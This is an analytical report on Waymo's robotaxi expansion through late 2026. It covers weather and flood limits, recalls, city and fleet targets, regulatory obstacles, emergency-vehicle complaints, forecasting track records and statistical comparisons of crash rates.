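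In California, Waymo's approved conditions still ruled out driving without a human aboard when snow or ice widely covered the road, which gives some idea of where the limit may lie. Those conditions do not apply in Colorado, where Chuang describes the boundaries of the service area as self-imposed. The European Union is stricter. According to The Next Web, regulators there approve the conditions a car may operate in, including the weather, and the car must bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches the limits of those conditions. Waymo will have to satisfy those rules in Munich, where it hopes to run a service by late 2027.

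Waymo could open in Denver before its cars can drive in snow, by offering rides on clear days and keeping the cars in their depot when snow covers the roads. That would be a useful service and a cautious way to begin, but it would not test the hardest part of Urmson's forecast. Denver's place on the list of Waymo cities is therefore weak evidence that the cars can handle winter driving. A record of trips on snowy days with nobody in the driver's seat would be much better evidence.

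Kast and Grainer (2026) reported on 6 October, in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*, that Waymo had begun testing there with nobody at the wheel. Waymo had listed Detroit among its growing operations a year earlier. Detroit gets somewhat less snow than Denver, but the snow tends to lie longer because the greyer winter has less sun to melt it.

Waymo had public riders in Denver before winter began, but in Detroit it could test driverless cars through part of a winter before admitting any. That testing will be less useful if Waymo puts specialists back behind the wheel when it snows, because it will learn less about what the cars do alone.

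Tesla's robotaxis were also on Detroit's streets by November, although its unsupervised service was still limited to Texas and Florida. Henry Payne, a car columnist for The Detroit News, told WJR that Michigan's changeable weather would help show how well each company's system worked outside the warm places where both had mostly operated. Snow is a test of Tesla's camera-only design because the cars have no other kind of sensor to rely on when a camera is blocked.

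### Floods in warm cities

Standing water is hard for a driverless car to judge because a flat, muddy surface hides the road. Cameras and lidar may detect the water without measuring its depth, which matters because a few inches can be harmless while a foot of fast-moving water can carry away a small car. Human drivers misjudge floods too, often fatally, but they may know that a particular dip in the road fills up in every storm.

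In early April 2026, an empty Waymo became stranded in floodwater in San Antonio, according to KEDT's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). On 20 April, another empty car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car, and drove on. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

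Waymo restricted its operations the same day, and four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a potentially impassable flooded lane. As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and stopped its cars from driving when and where such roads had a higher risk of flooding.

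This narrowed the operating conditions without correcting the software's decision to drive on. In its 11 May letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the permanent remedy, which the company was still developing.

The interim remedy could work only if Waymo knew in time where the water would be. Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to prepare for bad weather, according to Carscoops. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings had been in effect around San Antonio on 20 April. Waymo therefore probably had enough information in that case to keep the car off the road, and stricter rules could prevent a repeat.

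They could not do so in Atlanta a month later, when a storm on 20 May dropped so much rain so quickly that an empty Waymo got stuck before the Weather Service had issued any alert. At least one other Waymo got into difficulty in the same storm, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). A county-wide alert will sometimes come too late for one street, and then the car has to detect the danger on its own.

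TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that by 21 May Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and that San Antonio had been closed to riders since the earlier flood. The new halts in Texas were based only on the forecast. Waymo soon suspended service in Nashville too, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, bringing the total to more than half of the cities it then served.

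All six cities are in the South. Central Texas, which includes Austin and San Antonio, has some of the most dangerous flash floods in the country, a risk that average temperatures don't reveal. Snow was a good reason to leave Denver until later, but it was a poor predictor of how safe Waymo's cars would be in the cities it opened first.

### Closing for the weather

Waymo keeps its cars within their operating conditions by using service areas to limit where they drive and weather pauses to limit when. Its response to the San Antonio flood combined the two by ruling out certain roads at certain times. Passengers can check the fixed boundary of a service area before they decide to do without a car, but a weather pause may stop service across a whole city at a few hours' notice, when the weather also makes walking unpleasant.

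Waymo had used such pauses before the floods of 2026. It suspended service in San Francisco on Christmas Day 2025 because of a flash flood warning (Small, 2025, *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*). The two closures of November 2026 show how much the timing of a pause matters.

On 18 November heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco while Waymo's cars were still on the road. One stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few lanes still passable, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that it was one of several that held up traffic that day. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. It said it had followed the storm in advance and already reduced its fleet, according to *Waymo suspended its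 Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), from the incident database The Machine Record.

The car on Oak Street stopped at the water, as the one in San Antonio should have done. Stopping was much safer for any passengers than driving in, but it still caused trouble for everyone behind the car, because a car that correctly stops at the limit of its abilities then has to turn round or wait for somebody to move it. Kalra pointed out this weakness in 2016, and a better flood detector would not remove it.

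The following Sunday, Waymo announced that it would pause service across the Bay Area from 4 a.m. the next day, 23 November, before the worst weather arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) attributes the pause to forecasts of severe storms, the year's highest tides and official safety advice. Mayor Lurie, who had asked residents to avoid unnecessary travel, thanked the company. Earlier that month, California had temporarily barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several incidents, including one in which three cars entered an active construction zone.

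Closing early keeps empty cars from blocking streets that ambulances may need, but it also withdraws the service in freezing weather, when, as Waymo wrote in its winter account, riders most need reliable transport. Ford's Jim Farley argued in 2022 that a robotaxi company would need human-driven cars to fill in on such days. So far, Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis have filled in for Waymo, though they aren't part of its business.

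A San Francisco service loses fairly little business by closing a handful of times a year, and such closures are consistent with Krafcik's view that autonomy would always have some constraints. Denver gets measurable snow on about 30 days a year. If Waymo had to close on most of them, it would lose several weeks of business each winter, and its regular customers would have good reason to keep their own cars.

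## Waymo's expansion in 2025 and 2026

Waymo began carrying public riders in ten new cities in 2026, including Denver. It had taken until the middle of 2025 to reach its first five. The company now also has targets for weekly rides, fleet size and several foreign cities, and most of these targets have dates.

### What Waymo now forecasts

Waymo made its broadest forecast of the year in February 2026, when it announced its $16 billion funding round. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) said the company was "laying the groundwork" that year for services in more than 20 new cities, including London and Tokyo. Free Malaysia Today's *Waymo raises US$16bil to fuel global robotaxi expansion* (2026) attributes the statement to Waymo's co-chief executives, Tekedra Mawakana and Dmitri Dolgov. In the announcement, they gave no date by which most people could hail a Waymo.

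The wording was cautious, since a company can lay the groundwork in a city by mapping its streets. One investor was bolder in the same announcement, describing expansion to "20 additional cities and beyond". Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, also read the forecast as expansion into more than 20 cities during the year. Between the announcement and the end of October, Waymo opened in nine cities, far short of 20, though it has probably kept its promise about groundwork.

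The fleet targets are less official. In *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Stumpf (2026) relays a report from the news site Semafor, which cited unnamed people familiar with the plans. They said Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and wanted 8,000 by the end of the year.

| Target | Due | Stated | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million paid rides a week | End of 2026 | Waymo, 2025 | Over half a million |
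| 8,000 vehicles | End of 2026 | Semafor, October 2026 | About 4,000 |
| Service in London | End of 2026 | Waymo, late 2025 | Testing |
| Service in Washington, DC | End of 2026 | Waymo, late 2025 | Not open |
| Service in Munich | Late 2027 | Waymo, 2026 | Mapping and first tests |
| 20,000 vehicles | End of 2027 | Semafor, October 2026 | About 4,000 |
| Bookings through Waymo's own app in Austin and Atlanta | January 2028 | Waymo, November 2026 | Uber's app only |
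| First riders in Toronto | 2028 | Waymo, autumn 2026 | Preparing |

In late 2025, Levin listed five Waymo launches in an InsideEVs report: London, Washington, Miami, Dallas and Nashville. Waymo had public riders in the last three by April 2026.

Waymo's foreign plans are at an early stage. In August the company said it would start mapping Munich within weeks and test there with specialists at the wheel (Digital Journal, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). It has announced a service for the Madrid region but has not said when it will open. Waymo is testing in Tokyo, and it will test and validate a robotaxi based on Toyota's bZ4X electric SUV in Japan before taking it to other large markets (Furlong, *Waymo Is Turning Toyota's Electric SUV Into A Driverless Robotaxi*, 2026).

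Waymo is unlikely to reach a million rides a week by its end-of-year target. It provided more than 400,000 a week in February and, according to Stumpf, more than 500,000 in October, a rise of about a quarter in more than eight months. Doubling the October figure by the end of the year would require growth of about 7% a week. That figure may be too low, because Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September, which would leave fewer than 150,000 for its 12 cities outside California. But even if the October figure were 700,000, Waymo would need to grow by more than 40% in about ten weeks.

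### Fourteen cities or fifteen

Reports from August and September 2026 give different figures for the number of cities Waymo was in. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) gave 15 in mid-August, while ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) gave 11 a few days later. Waymo's own total on 1 September was 14.

The counts are consistent if The Star counted cities with driverless cars and the others counted cities with public riders. In August, Waymo had public riders in 11 cities and had announced driverless operations for its employees in four more, Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, which makes 15. Denver, San Diego and Tampa took their first public riders on 1 September, bringing that total to 14. Las Vegas had had driverless cars since July, according to Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in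 3 new cities*, and it opened to the public soon after the other three. Stumpf's September count of 15 cities in eight states supports this, because without Nevada there would be only seven.

The table shows Waymo's rollout as of the end of October 2026. The figures for service areas are the latest available, but they come from different dates, and Waymo has since enlarged some of the areas.

| City | First public driverless riders | Open to everyone | Area (square miles) |
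|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2019 | October 2020 | 315 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 2022 or 2023 | June 2024 | — |
| Los Angeles | 2024 | November 2024 | Over 120 |
| Austin | March 2025 | Yes, through Uber | — |
| Atlanta | June 2025 | Yes, through Uber | — |
| Miami | January 2026 | By June 2026 | 60 |
| Orlando | February 2026 | April 2026 | — |
| Dallas | February 2026 | August 2026 | — |
| Houston | February 2026 | August 2026 | — |
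| San Antonio | February 2026 | October 2026 | Over 60 |
| Nashville | April 2026 | June 2026 | — |
| San Diego | September 2026 | October 2026 | — |
| Tampa | September 2026 | October 2026 | — |
| Denver | September 2026 | By invitation | 60 |
| Las Vegas | Autumn 2026 | By invitation | 24 |

The areas for Phoenix and Los Angeles come from Waymo's *Where you can go*, and the Miami figure is the size of the zone when it opened, according to EVMagz. Anyone could ride in 13 of the 15 cities. In Austin and Atlanta, though, riders can book only through Uber's app, and Waymo plans to add bookings through its own app in January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026).

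Waymo does not always distinguish public access from invited access. On 8 July, it wrote of "over 10 cities where anyone can simply download an app" and hail a car. Only eight cities were open to everyone that day, and people in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio still had to wait for an invitation. Electrek made a similar mistake in September when it wrote that anyone could hail a ride in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, although it also reported that Waymo would let people in gradually.

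Waymo's service areas have grown faster than the number of cities it serves. On 27 October, Waymo said it would add nearly 250 square miles within a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area. That was slightly more than the entire area it served around Phoenix in late 2023.

### How Waymo chooses and orders its cities

Ten of Waymo's 15 cities are in California, Texas and Florida. A company that already operates in a state knows its rules and officials, and can more easily share staff and spare cars between nearby cities. Denver is the only one of the 15 that gets much snow. All eight states allowed Waymo to remove the driver, although California required it to get permission first. Waymo seems to have opened first where the weather and the law were favourable, a slightly broader version of the order Urmson described in 2016.

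Waymo also looks for demand and local partners. People in each new city can register their interest through Waymo's app, and tens of thousands had done so in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before the first rides. In Las Vegas, the company signed agreements with the Raiders football team, their stadium and the Venetian casino resort. It then opened pickup zones at two airport terminals when its service area was only 24 square miles. A small service area can be useful in a city where many visitors travel between the airport, the hotels and the stadium.

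Its next cities are more difficult. Waymo's map showed 30 American cities in August 2026, and Hong reports that it was serving 15 by the end of October and listed 15 more as "up next":

- Sacramento, Portland and Seattle in the west
- Minneapolis, St. Louis, Chicago and Detroit in the Midwest
- New Orleans and Charlotte in the South
- Pittsburgh, Washington, Baltimore, Philadelphia, New York and Boston in the east

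About ten of the cities on this list usually get snow every winter. Only one of the ten cities Waymo added in 2026 was snowy, but this list has too few cities without regular snow for Waymo to repeat that. How fast it adds cities in 2027 may depend on how its cars handle the winter that has just begun.

Waymo says that much of what it learns in one city carries over to the next. In August 2025 it told InsideEVs that operating in more than five large cities, and testing in Tokyo and across the United States, had made its system "robust and adaptable". Panigrahi had made the same argument about Phoenix and San Francisco. The 2026 openings support this claim. Waymo opened to the public in San Diego and Tampa only six weeks after its first invited riders, and its crash record in Atlanta has been similar to its record elsewhere.

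The company also expects its software to carry over between vehicles, but it introduces each new vehicle in stages. In July it began testing the Hyundai Ioniq 5 with a specialist at the wheel, although the same sixth-generation system was already driving its Ojai vans without one. It put the Ojai into service in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco before taking it to newer markets, to avoid introducing a new vehicle and entering a new city at the same time.

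In each new city, Waymo has to set up depots, chargers and airport agreements, and learn which streets flood. It opened to everyone in San Antonio six months later than in Orlando, after a flood had closed the San Antonio service.

### Cities held back by law

Waymo serves all of the nine most populous American cities except New York, Chicago and Philadelphia. In New York, the main obstacle has been the law. When Waymo began testing there in the summer of 2025, state law required a licensed driver behind the wheel, so it could not carry passengers without one. New York is also hard to drive in, which is why InsideEVs called it the "final boss."

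Washington had a similar restriction. When Waymo announced in 2025 that it would launch there the following year, the District of Columbia let companies test self-driving cars with a person on board but had no rules for a service without one. Waymo was in effect predicting that the city's politicians would act in time. Massachusetts had not authorised driverless taxis either, which affected Waymo's plans for Boston. In late October 2026, all three cities were still on the list of future locations.

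Waymo can shorten its testing by hiring more people or improving its software, but it can only lobby a legislature to change the law. This makes it hard to predict when service will start in New York. The need for a new law also gives taxi drivers and unions a way to stop the service altogether, which the San Diego transit agency that protested in California did not have.

### From 4,000 vehicles to 20,000

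To grow from 4,000 vehicles in late October 2026 to 20,000 at the end of 2027, Waymo must multiply its fleet by five in 14 months. That requires growth of about 12% a month, which would roughly quadruple the fleet in a year.

To meet the target for the end of 2026, Waymo would have to double its fleet from the time of Semafor's report, adding nearly 400 cars a week. It could then reach 20,000 cars by adding about 230 a week throughout 2027.

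Waymo has recently grown much more slowly than either rate. It recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. If that was the whole fleet, Waymo added only about 20 cars a week over the following ten months. This estimate is rough, because the recall may not have covered every car and Waymo may have retired some since. But the true rate would have to be about 20 times higher for 400 a week to match the recent trend.

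The ride and fleet targets for the end of 2026 are consistent with each other. Half a million rides a week from 4,000 cars is about 18 rides per car per day, and 8,000 cars at that rate would provide a million rides a week. If Waymo misses one target, it will probably miss the other.

At the same rate, 20,000 cars would give about 360,000 rides a day, a little over a third of the million a day that Waymo expected in 2018 from the same number of Jaguars. If Waymo meets its new target, it will have that many cars about five years later than it could have had the Jaguars.

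### How long one per cent would take

Waymo's total driverless miles rose from 220 million at the end of March 2026 to 270 million at the end of June. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the same pace of 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, Waymo would cover 200 million miles a year, or about one in every 15,000 of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive.

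One per cent of American driving would be 30 billion miles a year, 150 times what Waymo drove at its spring pace. How long that would take depends on the growth rate:

| Annual growth in miles | Time to grow 150-fold | One per cent reached |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, as in the fleet plan | 3.6 years | Around the start of 2030 |
| Twofold | 7.2 years | Summer 2033 |

The slower rate is closer to what Waymo has achieved. Its mileage in California grew by 18% between the spring and summer of 2026, a rate that would nearly double it in a year. Its national mileage has grown faster, from about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA, to more than four million the following June, according to Waymo.

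Neither rate would be easy to sustain for so long. Waymo's cars each drive about 50,000 miles a year, so it would need around 600,000 of them to reach one per cent. If the fleet quadrupled every year, Waymo would have to add 450,000 of those in the final year. Hyundai has spoken of making "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo in total. The calculation is also somewhat favourable to Waymo, because it includes miles driven without a passenger, which make up nearly half of Waymo's miles in California.

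That one per cent of miles would also be spread unevenly across the country. Residents of Phoenix or San Francisco might see driverless cars on every street by then, while people in most small towns might never have seen one. A national forecast is therefore a poor guide for any particular person, who mainly needs to know when the service will reach their own city.

### Vehicles, depots and passengers

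Waymo had about 300 Ojais in its commercial fleet in August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews. Most of the rest were Jaguars. Unless Waymo can buy many more Jaguars or quickly clear the Hyundais to drive without a human driver, almost all the cars it adds to reach 8,000 will have to be Ojais. In October, Waymo was increasing production of a new version at its plant in Mesa, Arizona, where it fits vehicles with its sensors and computers. That plant could limit Waymo's growth even if Hyundai and Zeekr deliver enough vehicles.

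Each car also needs somewhere to charge, and Stumpf points out that depot staff still vacuum the cars and plug them in. Remote assistance has to grow as well. In California, Waymo's assistants handle about one stop every 200 miles. At that rate, a fleet of 20,000 cars, each driving 1,000 miles a week as Waymo's do now, would stop for help about 100,000 times a week, or about ten times a minute.

Money does not seem to be the main limit on Waymo's growth for now. In October Waymo borrowed $5 billion, its first debt financing, on top of the $16 billion it raised in February. Even at $100,000 each, 16,000 more cars would cost $1.6 billion. But Hong reports that Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier, on revenue of $372 million. Waymo's own loss may be smaller, since the division includes other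 businesses. Alphabet's shares had just had their worst day since 2004, and although analysts blamed the search business, unhappy shareholders may have less patience with Waymo's losses.

Weak demand could be a more serious problem. In the summer of 2026, Waymo's cars drove many more miles in California without carrying more passengers. If that continues, 8,000 cars will not provide a million rides a week, and Waymo will have little reason to buy the next 12,000 until it opens service in more places.

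### Blocked emergency vehicles

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to developers of self-driving cars about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police, firefighters and ambulances. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that cars had driven into active emergency scenes and failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison said the failures could not be dismissed as rare "edge cases" and called the problem a "functional insufficiency". He gave companies until the end of the month to explain how they would fix it.

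The letter did not name a company, but Waymo has by far the largest driverless fleet in the country, and local media had reported several incidents involving its cars. In late May, a Waymo car partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building in Dallas. San Francisco's fire officials had complained about the same problem in 2023.

Morrison's inquiry was less formal than an investigation. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) notes that NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation, though it often does over similar concerns, and that it was unclear how the agency would punish a company. A human driver who obstructs an emergency crew can face a fine or jail. NHTSA said in the letter that it wanted to remove obstacles to the technology, so it probably did not intend to stop the expansion. Cities and states that have not yet allowed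 driverless taxis may take the complaint more seriously, since their fire departments would have to deal with the cars.

Such faults become more urgent as the fleet grows. If Waymo's cars keep getting in the way at the same rate per mile, a fleet five times as large will do it five times as often. To keep the number of incidents from rising, Waymo would have to cut the rate by 80% in 14 months.

Waymo's record with school buses is a reason to doubt that it can always fix problems quickly. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo drove past a stopped bus while children were getting off. Because Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week, the agency reasoned that there had probably been other cases. In December Waymo recalled its 3,067 cars to update their software. The NTSB is investigating further incidents with school buses in Austin, including two in January 2026,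 after the recall. NHTSA has since opened a review of the recall, citing a large number of reports of Waymos passing school buses that had their red lights flashing or stop arms out.

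## How a staged rollout differs from a launch date

Ford said in 2016 that its driverless cars would be in commercial use in 2021, and by the end of 2021 it had clearly missed the date. Urmson's forecast, that the cars would come gradually over three to thirty years, was harder to test because almost any outcome short of complete failure would have fitted it. Gradual forecasts have turned out more accurate than launch dates, but they are of little use if nobody can say beforehand what would prove them wrong.

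A staged forecast can be tested when each stage has a place, a condition and a date. For example, a Denver resident with a phone could check the forecast that "by March 2028, anyone in Denver will be able to hail a car with nobody at the wheel while snow covers the roads." A forecast that "driverless cars will gradually spread to snowy cities" can't be proven wrong, because it has no specific city or deadline.

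It also matters whether a forecaster means a date as the earliest or the latest possible. Shladover used to give 2040 as an earliest date, telling people that Level 5 cars would not be feasible until after then. In Scientific American he complained that people began quoting him as saying the cars would arrive in 2040, and said he now gave the date as 2075.

### Brooks's dated predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has come closer than any developer to making a testable forecast of a staged rollout. On 1 January 2018 he published a table of predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most had an earliest date, marked NET for "no earlier than", and a few also had a latest date, marked BY. He expected driverless taxis to begin in certain cities or parts of them, perhaps only at certain hours and in certain weather.

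| Milestone | Brooks's earliest date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2022 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020, and Cruise began charging in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Services in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo had public riders in ten by February 2026 |
| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo had 15 by the end of October |
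| A service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points, even in a limited area | 2032 | Waymo opened San Francisco to everyone in June 2024 |
| Services on all streets in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Not yet |

Brooks was much closer to the truth than the executives of the time. He keeps a chart of 20 predictions they had made by 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that 18 of these were due by the end of 2025 and that none of the 18 had come true, even late.

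His worst miss was 2032. He concedes that Waymo offers something that "looks and feels like" the service he described, eight years early, but he does not fully count it because remote staff help the cars. By SAE's definitions those cars are driverless, so the prediction failed. His original post contains a better defence. He said there that his milestones were about sustainable businesses, not demonstrations, and the Alphabet division that includes Waymo was still losing about $2 billion a quarter in 2026.

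The dispute shows how hard it is to define a stage in advance. Brooks's ten-city milestone also required that people drive the same cars at other times. Waymo's taxis don't work that way, so strictly speaking nobody has reached it. Even the dates need checking against the original, because his later tables give 2021 for the first milestone, while the 2018 post gives 2022.

Another weakness of an earliest date is that it can be wrong only if the event happens sooner. If no city ever got a driverless taxi, every NET prediction in the table would still be correct. Brooks took more of a risk when he predicted that a major city would ban human-driven cars from a large area between 2027 and 2031. He now thinks the 2031 date is in "grave danger", because almost no city has considered such a ban.

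In the summer of 2026, Brooks ruled early on the 50-city milestone in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He relaxed his definition of a driverless service to allow remote assistance, though not an employee in either front seat, and still predicted that 50 cities would not have such services before 2028. He reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in a year.

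Waymo grew faster than he assumed, but it would still have to a little more than triple its 15 cities to break the forecast. The forecast will probably hold, because Waymo had named only 15 more American cities to expand to, and it serves all of Tesla's eight cities except Fort Worth. People could still dispute the count, because Mesa, Chandler and San José are each among the country's 100 biggest cities, and Waymo's total is higher if suburbs and neighbouring cities count separately.

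Brooks has been less successful at predicting which companies would matter. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. By mid-November Tesla was carrying passengers in eight cities with no staff in the cars.

### Right date, wrong car

In 2016, Shladover forecast Level 4 cars within a decade. They arrived in that time, but as city taxis rather than the private freeway cars he had mainly expected. He expected those freeway cars to drive themselves only in fair weather and only where engineers had mapped every sign and lane marking. If a part failed, the car would "limp home" or pull into a special refuge beside the road.

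He was right that the cars would need good weather and detailed maps at first. But he also thought that automated driving would need basic breakthroughs in software engineering, and that machine learning was not an obvious answer. Waymo reached city streets with a system that relies heavily on machine learning.

Anyone who had planned around his date would have done well, but freeway refuges would have been a poor investment. He forecast Level 5 cars for 2075, which is still decades away, and said they could come sooner, "but not by much", so a much earlier arrival would prove him wrong.

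### What a stage protects against

A company opens in stages because it does not know all the faults in its cars, and each fault causes harm less often in a small fleet. Suppose a fault causes one injury for every million miles. A hundred cars each driving 1,000 miles a week would take about ten weeks, on average, to cause the first injury. Twenty thousand cars would cause about 20 injuries in the first week, perhaps before anyone had worked out what was wrong.

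A staged rollout is also easier to scale back. When Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones in the spring of 2026, the company stopped using freeways and kept its taxis running on city streets. It could do so at once because it owned the cars and had not promised anyone a freeway ride. A company that had sold the same cars to commuters would have had to take away a feature they had paid for.

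The miles driven at one stage can also provide evidence about whether the next stage is safe, but how much evidence they provide depends on how rare the danger is.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has driven n miles without a particular kind of crash. Its true rate of such crashes may still be above zero, since it may have been lucky. If these crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the car would have rn of them on average over that distance, and the probability of having none is e^(−rn).

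To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that probability to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

If a car's crash rate were higher than 3/n per mile, it would have more than a 95% chance of crashing at least once in n miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million miles without a crash, for example, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below three per million miles.

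By the same rule, dividing three by the human rate gives the distance needed to show that a car is at least as safe as human drivers. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

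| Event | Human rate | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, United States | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |
| Crashes with a serious or fatal injury, Waymo's cities | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Reported injuries, United States | 0.77 per million miles | 3.9 million |
| Crashes with any injury, Waymo's cities | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |

RAND's injury rate counts injured people across the country. Waymo's is much higher, partly because it counts vehicles in injury crashes on city streets and adds an estimate for unreported crashes.

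About a million miles can therefore be informative about injuries, even if there is an injury crash. One such crash raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so it would take roughly 1.3 million miles to show that a car beat the local human rate. A fleet of 100 Waymos could drive that far in about three months, but would need more than 50 years to drive 275 million miles.

Estimating the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock found that a company would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate a rate near the human one to within 20%. They concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release, and that regulators would need rules that could change as evidence came in. A staged rollout is one answer, since the company collects most of the evidence after it opens the service,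 while passengers and other road users bear the remaining risk.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 183 instead of 1,024), and 95% fewer with a serious or fatal injury (about three instead of 58). There were 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

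Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, using the reports NHTSA requires. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and traffic counts in the same counties, including only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so it gives more weight to human crash rates where its cars drive most.

The human figure for injuries also includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported to police. The correction makes only a modest difference to the result. Without it, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage to about 74%. Waymo applies no such correction to serious injuries.

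The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. The difference was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 for Waymo and 169 expected for human drivers. These include crashes in which another driver hits a Waymo from behind, which the software has fewer ways to prevent.

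Waymo's employees wrote or co-wrote much of the research behind these figures. Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* raises this as an objection, citing Bloomberg. Waymo replies that journals have peer-reviewed the papers and that anyone can download the data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes a defender of the figures who agreed that outside evaluation would be more credible, but said that "no one else has picked up the baton".

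The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has since found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile in four cities, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). This is the best reason to believe Waymo's figure, although the institute had to use the company's own mileage. Other operators do not publish theirs. Companies must report crashes but not miles, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for the rest of the industry, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

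Insurance claims provide another check, and they help answer the complaint that Waymo compares new cars with old ones. In a 25-million-mile study that the insurer Swiss Re led in collaboration with Waymo, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

Gizmodo also objects that Waymo drove mostly on city streets, while about a quarter of human driving is on highways. Waymo leaves freeways out of the human figures too, so this does not bias the comparison, but the 82% figure cannot be applied to freeways, where the construction-zone failures happened.

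It is still unclear how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on deaths. Waymo's total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. Waymo includes fatal crashes in its serious category and publishes no separate result for them, saying it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

### What five cities show about the next one

Waymo's analysis covers five metropolitan areas. Waymo added Atlanta to the analysis only in June 2026, as it announced in *From the road* (Waymo, 2026). By then the company was serving 11 cities, according to NetChoice, a technology trade group, so the analysis left out more than half of them.

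| Area | Million miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. Its worst area has about 1.7 times as many injury crashes per mile as its best, while for human drivers the ratio is more than three. The software seems to perform fairly consistently, and the percentage reduction in crashes depends largely on how dangerous the local human driving is. A reasonable guess for another large, warm city would therefore be between 0.5 and 1 injury crashes per million miles, though the percentage reduction would be harder to guess.

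It takes a long time for Waymo's record in a new city to show how its rate of serious-injury crashes compares with that of human drivers. Waymo had no such crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but by the rule of three, its true rate there could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. Confidence about its safety in Atlanta therefore has to come mainly from the other cities. In Los Angeles, where Waymo also had no serious-injury crashes, the upper limit is about 0.04 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15.

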